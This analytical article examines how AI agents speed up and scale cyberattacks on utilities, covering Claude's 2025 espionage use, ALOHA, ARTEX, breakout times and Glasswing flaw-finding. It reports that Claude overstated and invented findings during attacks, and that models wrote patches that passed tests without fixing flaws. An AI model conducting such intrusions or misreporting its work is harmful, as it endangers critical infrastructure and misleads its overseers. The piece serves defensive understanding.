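Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. It based the estimate on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it counted a unit of work. According to Anthropic's shorter public summary, the operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign. For example, they approved the move from scouting to breaking in and the use of stolen passwords. The intruder in Monterrey a few months later stepped in far more often.

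At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary originally put the rate at thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected it a day later. The corrected figure is still a peak, reached with several copies of the model running at once, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a single agent can work through an attack.

Two worked examples in the full account are more useful:

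| Phase | Time Claude worked | Time the operator spent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, breaking in and looking around | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database and sorting it | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Each phase still took hours, even though the system could send several requests per second. The operator's share of the time was only 3 to 5%, so the group clearly saved a great deal of labour, but how much sooner it finished is less clear. Anthropic says the same work would have taken a human team vast amounts of time, but it did not time one, and nobody else has published a comparison for this campaign.

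The operator's minutes also include only the time spent reviewing and approving, not the time finished work sat waiting. Six approvals that each waited 12 hours overnight would add three days to a campaign. Anthropic says some of the work stretched over several days, with Claude picking up where it had left off, but it doesn't say how much of that time Claude was idle.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the work. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate. Models have improved a lot since September 2025. Moses said the agent in Amazon's decoy made no syntax errors, but a model can still type a command correctly and draw a false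 conclusion from the result.

### A simulated water plant

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, has tested its AI agent, ALOHA, on a simulated water plant. ALOHA, which runs on Claude, recreates the steps of a known attack from a defender's written description. The defender can then replay the attack to see whether new protections work.

ALOHA took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps against a model of a water treatment plant, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The laboratory estimates that the job would typically take weeks, but that figure does not come from a timed trial. If the job would take three weeks, ALOHA was about 40 times faster counting only working hours and almost 170 times faster counting all hours.

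Loc Truong, who led the work, said that one small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes, which would make ALOHA more than 100,000 times faster. But ALOHA took three hours to complete 100 steps, or nearly two minutes a step, so it must have spent almost all its time on something other than carrying out actions.

At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a person about eight hours. People spend the remaining weeks preparing the attack and correcting mistakes. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes programmers sifting through hundreds of tools, recreating the setting of the attack and fixing errors by hand. Most of ALOHA's advantage probably came from doing that work faster.

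Some of the work was done before timing began. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that the researchers had already built tools that made it easier for Claude to act on a network. When one of these tools, which was unreliable, failed during a run, Claude switched to another known technique that served the same purpose. This is an example of the second kind of speed, but nobody reported how long the switch took.

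The exercise took place in summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed. A repeat today might well take less than three hours. But it would still measure only how fast an agent can rebuild an attack that someone has already designed and described. Real attackers also have to choose a plant, break into it and learn how its equipment behaves, and in Ukraine those tasks took months.

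AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports a similar comparison from the same project. One person needed 20 to 30 days to turn a criminal gang's leaked handbook into working tests, while ALOHA needed about an hour. Here too, the gang had already worked out the attack methods.

Progress is less even on physical devices. Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to develop attack code for a programmable logic controller. Getting any code to run took eight hours, and the researchers had to steer the model out of several dead ends. It then produced two working versions in 12 minutes, but made the controller unusable when it tried to improve them. An attacker working in a laboratory could replace the device, but in a real plant the same mistake might alert the staff.

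### A company breached in ten hours

A ransomware case from 2026 comes closer to timing a whole operation. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how an extortionist's AI agents broke through successive layers of a company's defences in under ten hours. Unit 42 thinks human operators would have needed about two weeks.

In calendar time, that is roughly 34 times faster. If two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, it is only eight times faster, and the rest of the gain comes from agents working through the night. Several agents also worked in parallel, so some of the time saved comes from using more than one.

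The evidence for AI use comes partly from the attacker, who boasted about it during the ransom negotiations. But investigators also found signs of several agents running at once and passing notes between sessions, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). The agents used more than 50 techniques, none of them especially new. Despite their speed, they failed to plant one kind of backdoor because the company restricted who could approve changes to its system configuration.

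In this case and the two before it, people had set up the agents or their tools before the attack, and the published times leave out most of that work. The extra time matters only to an attacker who doesn't already have a good framework. Setup may also be getting faster, since Dragos estimated that AI cut tool-building in Monterrey from days or weeks to hours.

### Breakout times

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, when the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes. By 2024 the average for criminal intrusions was 48 minutes. It fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout that year took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026).

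These numbers come from a company that sells protection against intrusions, and they cover only the attacks it saw. The average combines criminals who used AI with criminals who didn't, so it can't show how much of the speed is due to AI. It was also already falling before AI agents could break into systems.

Even the record 27-second breakout was human-run. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had called it machine speed, but in September 2026 he said he had been wrong and that it was "human speed with better tools", Columbus reports.

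Hackers have also found ways other than AI to save time. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access to others. The security firm Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the sellers now install the buyers' software in advance. A group that tricks employees over the phone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, according to CrowdStrike's August 2026 hunting report.

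The 2025 average may also understate what agents can do now. By October, CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. But comparisons over time are getting harder. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that the hunting report used to count only intrusions in which a person typed the commands, and that this year's edition adds automated attacks. CrowdStrike is also moving away from breakout time and has not settled on a replacement.

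Breakout time is also a weak measure for a utility because it ends when the intruder reaches a second machine. That machine is usually another office computer, and the intruder may still be far from controlling a pump.

### An illustrative 100-day operation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human team needs 100 days to attack a utility. It spends 70 days on work that AI can speed up, such as mapping the network, searching stolen files and writing code. It spends the other 30 on things that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for an employee to open an email, obtaining test equipment and holding off until a chosen date.

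If AI does the 70 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 3.5 days. The other 30 days don't change, so the whole operation takes 33.5 days instead of 100, which is about three times faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Other values give very different results:

| Days that AI can speed up | Speed-up on those days | New total | Overall gain |
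|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 5 times | 44 days | 2.3 times |
| 70 of 100 | 20 times | 33.5 days | 3.0 times |
| 70 of 100 | 1,000 times | 30.1 days | 3.3 times |
| 90 of 100 | 20 times | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| 99 of 100 | 20 times | 6 days | 16.8 times |

Going from a 20-fold to a 1,000-fold speed-up saves less than four days, while extending the 20-fold speed-up to another 20 days of work saves 19. The time saved therefore depends mostly on how much of an attack AI can take over. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, expected attackers to automate the parts that need neither creativity nor deep expertise, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*. If she is right, much of the work of understanding a plant would still happen at human speed. If AI can do that work too, the lower rows of the table become more realistic.

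The formula oversimplifies by treating the stages as if they happened one after another, when a team can write code while it waits for someone to open an email. It also leaves out any new work that AI creates. For example, three days of checking a model's false findings would raise the total from 33.5 days to 36.5.

### The defender's clock

Greater speed helps an attacker only if it lets them finish before the defender removes them. In the invented example, a utility that takes 60 days to find and remove intruders would stop the 100-day human operation but not the 33.5-day one. The speedup would make no difference if the utility took 20 days or 200, because it would stop both operations in the first case and neither in the second.

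In some intrusions at utilities, including those by Volt Typhoon and those at the Ukrainian power companies, the attackers stayed inside for months or years and had no need to hurry. But at the smaller Polish heating plant, the intruders explored the control network for about a week. An AI agent that did the same in an afternoon would have left the staff far less time to notice.

CrowdStrike used to advise defenders to detect an intruder in one minute, investigate in ten and remove the intruder within 60. Meyers told Columbus that this rule is "kind of dead". When intruders took almost two hours on average to spread beyond the first machine, a defender who met the 60-minute target had time to spare. The average has since fallen to 29 minutes, so a defender who meets the target is often too late to stop the intruder from spreading.

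In September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports software flaws, using two zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available). According to DIVD's account in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026), AI agents then took full control of the server within seconds. In the attackers' scripts, DIVD found notes in which the agent justified its own actions, which DIVD thought a human would not bother to write.

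DIVD reported taking 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. A person who needed an hour or two to take over the server would also have finished long before the response began. The agents' speed mattered mainly in the first 19 minutes, when a slower intruder might have been caught halfway. After that, most of the delay came from the defenders, whose volunteers had to gather in person.

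Columbus dates the attack to September 21, but Muncaster reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on September 24, which is hard to reconcile with a detection time of 19 minutes. The attackers got some data but did not reach the whole network. DIVD credits its responders and its having divided the network into separate parts, a protection that does not depend on anyone reacting quickly.

### Should containment be automatic?

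On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* advised organisations to stop waiting for people to act. "Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI and does not imply abilities beyond a human's. The notice covers campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, some of them run with the freely available agent ARTEX. It lists faster decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent.

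It advises letting software take the basic containment steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and then having staff review what happened. Usually, a person looks at an alert before deciding what to do. Automating these steps would have removed most of DIVD's 19-hour wait.

Letting security software isolate office computers automatically usually makes sense. If it wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop, the accountant loses an hour's work. This kind of automation also helped the Polish heating plant, where security software stopped the wiper without waiting for approval.

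Control-room engineers have good reasons to be more hesitant. If software isolates the operators' screens, pumps keep running and tanks keep filling, but the operators cannot tell whether the water level is safe. If it isolates a controller that depends on readings from elsewhere, the controller may act on old readings or stop its equipment. Restarting can also take much longer than stopping, because staff may have to inspect the equipment and bring it back in a set order.

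False alarms therefore do more harm in a plant than in an office, where a system that wrongly isolates one machine a month is a nuisance. The same error rate could interrupt a plant's operations 12 times a year, perhaps more often than attackers ever would.

When attacks on US water utilities in 2026 stopped operators from monitoring their systems, some had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An automatic defence that cut off operators' monitoring screens could have similar results.

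A plant can keep running while isolated, however. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating power after the grid operators lost contact with them. A utility could let software cut the link between its office and control networks, or shut off remote access, while the controllers and operators' screens stay on. This would work only if the plant can run without the office network, which the utility would need to test beforehand.

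People would still make the decisions about the equipment itself, so they have to be reachable. Tim Burke, a technology consultant, told Muncaster that organisations should know in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. SANS illustrates the risk with a fictional attack in which the alarms go off over a weekend, but at the wrong level of urgency, and nobody on call is paged.

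## Can AI agents attack many utilities at once?

In the 2025 espionage campaign, the human operators spent 3 to 5% as much time on each phase of an intrusion as Claude did. At that ratio, one person could in theory run 20 to 30 intrusions at once.

### The copying argument

Few people know how to attack a power grid, because it takes years to learn both computer networks and industrial equipment. The 2015 attack on three Ukrainian power companies took about 20 people. If staffing rose in proportion, an attack on 30 companies would take about 200, any of whom might make a mistake or reveal the plan.

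An AI agent is software, so an attacker with a working agent can run more copies and pay only for the computing. If one copy costs $50 a day to run, a hundred cost $5,000 a day. The copies can start within minutes, and each is as skilled as the original.

The argument assumes that a single agent can sometimes get into a utility, and that the work left for people stays small as the number of targets grows. If an operator has to spend a day on each utility, 100 utilities still take 100 days of human work, however many agents are running.

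Amazon's investigators found that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026). Amazon's CJ Moses, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), thought the attacker was one person or a small group, and said that the same scale would have taken a much larger and more skilled team without AI.

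### Attempts, entries and physical effects

A report that AI agents "attacked 100 utilities" could mean that they tried to break into 100 networks, that they got into 100, or that the water stopped in 100 towns on the same day. Public evidence of attempts is plentiful and evidence of successful break-ins is fairly good, but there is no confirmed case of simultaneous physical effects involving AI.

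Attackers can scan far more targets than they break into. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes records of one attacker's campaign that investigators found on a server. The attacker used AI tools to help run an automated system that scanned millions of targets and confirmed just over 900 break-ins, or fewer than one in 1,000.

According to Arete, a security company, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents in late August 2026 to develop and launch attacks on one company's print-management software, and got into systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Anthropic reported a smaller campaign in August 2025, in which one criminal using Claude potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare and emergency services.

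| Campaign | Attempts | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 organisations | Four, according to ZeroFox |
| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | Unknown | Potentially 17 or more organisations |
| Network devices, early 2026 | Unknown | More than 600 devices |
| Mass scanning, reported April 2026 | Millions of targets | More than 900 |
| Print-management software, August 2026 | Unknown | 395 organisations |

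These attackers were after data, money or access. The most widespread physical disruption of utilities came from the 2026 attacks on US water systems, and no source shows that AI played a part in them. On 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted the control systems of more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota alone, according to the SANS Institute's *SEC536*. So people can already disrupt many small utilities at almost the same time if the equipment is exposed and similar enough.

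An attacker who wants to disrupt every utility on the same day also has to keep each foothold until the last one is ready. If defenders removed 5% of the remaining footholds every day, an attacker who began with 100 would have about 21 left after 30 days. Agents that break in faster shorten the wait, but they still have to stay hidden during it, as Volt Typhoon's human operators did for years by keeping their activity to a minimum.

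### ARTEX

The main public example of attackers using AI agents at scale is ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. In a penetration test, an organisation has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. Users describe a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into tasks for AI agents.

Artex's developer, whom the press has identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, released the tool in July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August. Either way, attackers were using it within weeks. On 8 October the developer acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer withdrew it that month, but copies, modified versions and a commercial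 edition remain available.

The FBI issued its first notice about the ARTEX framework on 13 November. The notice, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates malicious use to at least August and lists ten affected industries, including energy, healthcare and telecommunications but not water. The FBI said the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

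Neither of the campaigns that the FBI singled out targeted a utility. In one, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they broke into a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI did not say how many of those attempts succeeded.

The notice came out during a run of major US outages, including a nationwide halt to flights, and the timing encouraged suspicion. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX.

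On 5 December the FBI called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that this widened the warning from one tool to the whole class. The notice counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, so a campaign against "critical infrastructure" might not involve power or water. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were.

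The best official evidence that AI agents have reached infrastructure organisations is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), because the agency dealt with the incidents itself. By November it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not say how many of the infrastructure organisations were utilities, or whether any attacker had reached operational technology. A spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

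CISA thinks the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their techniques. Trying more routes could matter a great deal for a utility with one forgotten remote connection. A human team with other targets might give up before finding it, but an agent can keep searching at very little cost.

ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the work. Choosing targets affects which utilities are attacked more than how many, because giving a framework a list of 50 utilities takes little longer than giving it a list of five. The need for supervision limits the number more, but that limit may be weakening. Greig cites Amazon's published findings, in which Moses, after studying ARTEX campaigns, says such frameworks now run sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

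### What counts of ARTEX installations measure

Researchers have tried to measure how widely ARTEX has spread by counting its consoles, the web pages from which users control their agents. The FBI cited more than 1,600 in early November. Recorded Future counted almost 3,000 servers that month. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 consoles, from data collected between 1 June and 24 November.

The largest number covers almost six months, so it may include consoles that their users have since shut down. It might also count a console twice if the console moved to a new address. The smaller numbers are probably closer to how many were running at one time.

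All three counts include only consoles that researchers can see from the public internet. They miss consoles behind firewalls, where a careful attacker would put one, and include those that belong to security researchers and legitimate testers. Finding a console also doesn't show how many agents its owner runs, what they target or whether they succeed. A console might control 100 agents working through a list of power companies, or it might belong to a student who tried the software once.

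The counts are better evidence about the effect of the withdrawal. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer took the software down. Some of the new users were probably researchers drawn by the publicity, but the withdrawal clearly did not stop ARTEX from spreading.

### Rising attacks in Britain and Japan

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an increase across sectors. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold.

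"Marked" could mean a doubling or a tenfold increase. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because attacks can increase without keeping pace with discoveries.

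The NCSC has also forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). That sounds less urgent than CISA's account of incidents that have already happened, but the agencies may be describing different things. An AI agent in a water company's billing system would count as an incident at an infrastructure organisation even if it never reached the pumps.

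Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI.

Neither the British statement nor the Japanese figure counts attacks on infrastructure specifically. Japan's regulator deals with personal data, so its figures would include a hacked online shop but might omit an attack that stopped a pump without exposing anyone's data. Breach reports can also multiply without more break-ins if many customers of a single hacked supplier each file a report.

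### Five attempts at a 3-in-10 chance

Suppose that one attempt to break into a utility succeeds 3 times in 10, the rate that one AI model achieved on a simulated network in April 2026. Newer models do better, so the number is only an illustration. Each attempt fails with probability 0.7. If an attacker makes five independent attempts, all five fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

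1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

Ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 97%, so an agent that usually fails can still be a serious threat if an attacker can afford to run it repeatedly.

The calculation only works if the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one does not help predict the results of the others. But copies of the same agent use the same model and tools, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

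Two security companies have tested this kind of weakness in ARTEX. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs in a cloud environment containing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. ARTEX touched one in every run, usually within five minutes. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which NebuSec's decoy systems ran the researchers' code in the agent's workspace in 41 of 44 runs. The decoys targeted a particular version of ARTEX, and David warns that the result is not a real-world success rate. Both companies' tests still suggest that a defence that fools one copy will usually fool others.

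Shared mistakes greatly change the odds. In every row of the table below, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so an attacker who tries once at each of five utilities gets into 1.5 of them on average.

| How the five attempts are related | At least one succeeds | At least three succeed | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Half the time the method fails everywhere; otherwise each attempt has a 60% chance | 49% | 34% | 4% |
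| The method works everywhere or nowhere | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An attacker who needs to breach only one utility does best when the attempts are independent, because failing at one doesn't make failure at the others more likely. An attacker who wants to disrupt all five at once has almost no chance with independent attempts, but a 30% chance if the attempts all succeed or fail together. The similarity between copies of an AI agent therefore hurts a thief looking for any victim but may help a state that wants a widespread blackout.

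Defenders also lower an attacker's chance of success when they notice a failed attempt. Suppose an attacker tries to break into one utility up to five times in a row, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that staff permanently close the route. The attacker's chance of getting in falls to about 46%, from 83% without that response. Making all five attempts at once would give staff less time to react, but the attack would be easier to notice. If the attempts target five different utilities, a warning from the first victim helps the others only if it reaches them in time.

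### What limits parallel attacks

The price of computing seems to be a weak deterrent so far. The FBI found that the attackers' ARTEX installations it examined mostly used Chinese models, partly because they were cheap. According to Greig, Amazon found groups that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the computing needed to steal more keys. Cost would matter more if an agent needed weeks to learn how a particular plant works, but the published campaigns give little idea of what that would cost.

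**AI providers can ban attackers.** If 100 agents depend on one account, closing it stops them all. Anthropic disrupted the 2025 extortion campaign after discovering it. But ARTEX users can switch to another provider's model, buy access from illegal resellers, or run an open-weight model themselves, which no provider can shut off.

**Attacking many utilities at once risks detection.** The NCSC says current agent frameworks are easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attacking more targets also raises the chance of hitting a decoy. If one target in 100 is a decoy, an attacker who tries ten has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one, while an attacker who tries 500 is almost certain to.

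Decoys can reveal details of an attacker's campaign as well as the attacker's presence. According to Moses, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November that included the working memory of the attackers' campaigns. But a small water company may have nobody watching its network.

**People have to check the results.** The attacker in The DFIR Report's account had automated the break-ins but still sorted through the access gained, checked stolen data and decided which victims deserved more attention. If a person spent an hour on each of 900 successful break-ins, that would take more than 22 forty-hour weeks. Better models could take over much of this sorting, but they would have to be reliable, because an agent that wrongly reports control of a pump could ruin a carefully timed attack.

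Utilities can run different systems, which adds work for anyone attacking several of them. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers had to learn three different grid-management systems to attack three companies. The attacker who broke into 600 devices in early 2026 avoided such work by moving on whenever a target was well defended. Inside networks, that attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated routes, according to Amazon's report, quoted in Carrier Management (2026).

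A criminal who will accept any victim can move on from a well-defended target, but an attacker trying to black out a particular city can't switch to a less well-defended power company elsewhere. The breach of a company in under ten hours later in the year shows that agents have become more capable since February, so there are probably fewer targets worth abandoning now.

### Shared equipment and suppliers

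Separately owned utilities also often use similar equipment. Thousands of sites buy controllers from a few manufacturers, and according to The Record, the energy, water and agricultural industries all use them. A method developed for one site may therefore work at many others, as with the remote-access devices in Poland and in the bottom row of the table.

The US water attacks support this reply. The SANS Institute reports that after the disruption in Minnesota, the FBI and CISA urged utilities to take controllers off the public internet and singled out particular models from one manufacturer.

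An attacker can reach many organisations even more directly by breaking into a supplier they share. The attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 organisations all followed from a break-in at one backup company. According to Greig, ARTEX agents can map which organisations trust one another and then attack the weaker partner. A utility that protects its own network well may still rely on a small maintenance contractor with remote access to dozens of plants.

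This reply is stronger for break-ins than for physical effects. Two towns may use the same controller, one to fill a reservoir and the other to add chlorine, so the same change to its program would have different effects. An attacker could switch off equipment at both without knowing much about either, but would need to know each site to cause a particular kind of damage at both.

Sharing manufacturers and contractors can help defenders too. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer, and a contractor can close its remote connections to all its clients at once. But each utility has to install the fix on its own controllers, and a small utility may wait until it can safely stop its pumps.

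## Does AI give attackers knowledge they lacked?

An attacker who wants to disrupt a water plant can use three kinds of knowledge: software flaws that nobody else has found, published flaws that the plant has not yet fixed, and an understanding of the equipment, both how a controller works in general and what it does at that plant. AI models have become very good at finding new flaws, but in attacks so far they have mostly helped people use known ones. They help least with the details of a particular plant, which are rarely public.

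### Flaws that nobody has found

On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar jump on puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

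Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos. The project gives software companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count:

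| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review. But the main obstacle is clearly how fast people can check, report and fix flaws. In its first update on Glasswing, in May, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become vastly easier and that people could not keep up.

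Maintainers have since fixed a larger share of the reported flaws, but the backlog has grown. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws left unfixed had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

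The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws that maintainers had fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Anthropic's number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

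VulnCheck has a stronger case about the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. That is hard to reconcile with the results from outside firms, which confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But curl is only one project, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and they count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

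AI could in principle write the fixes too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varying conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models rarely succeeded. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but not others, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but as of 2026 AI has made finding flaws much easier than fixing them.

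### Do attackers benefit from the new discoveries?

The gap between finding and fixing flaws favours attackers because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to repair nearly every serious one. Attackers also don't have to write reports or worry about breaking somebody's software.

Reported flaws stay secret while maintainers work on them, but someone else, possibly an attacker with a similar model, can find the same flaw independently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and argues that the longer a flaw waits for a fix, the more likely someone else is to find it.

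Defenders had a head start because Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos, but that head start may already be over. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months in cyber skills (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If so, models about as capable as the April version of Mythos became available for anyone to download between August and November 2026.

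In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit built with AI and planned to use it on a large scale. Google found the flaw in time and worked with the software's maker to close it, The Next Web reports.

Statistics from the first half of 2026 do not suggest that there were many such attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same share as for flaws in general. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. That share should have risen if AI were supplying attackers with many secret flaws.

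These numbers may miss some secret flaws, because researchers can count one only after somebody notices an attack that uses it, and a state preparing for war might save its best ones. The data also end in June, before open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos.

It is also unclear how much this matters for pumps and breakers. Anthropic's public count covers open-source software, but manufacturers usually keep their controllers' software private. New flaws could still help an intruder enter a utility's office network, though attackers have rarely needed them to attack the equipment itself. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen passwords, and those who altered American water controllers in 2026 probably connected with ordinary engineering software.

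### Known flaws that remain open

A published flaw normally receives a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue that both defenders and attackers read. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year by 13 November 2026. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, just over twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

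Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Using VulnCheck's measure, Garrity found that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Known exploited flaws still rose by 10% from the previous six months, to 495, but published flaws rose by 45%.

The number of flaws attackers use can therefore grow even if the percentage stays the same. If attackers used 1.4% of 50,000 flaws one year and 1.4% of 100,000 the next, the number in use would double from 700 to 1,400. Defenders also have to work out which 1.4% to worry about. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that to do this, organisations should consider not just severity scores but also whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and what would happen if they did.

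Once attackers choose a flaw, they often move quickly. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers first used serious flaws an average of three days after they were published. They began exploiting 71% of the flaws within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

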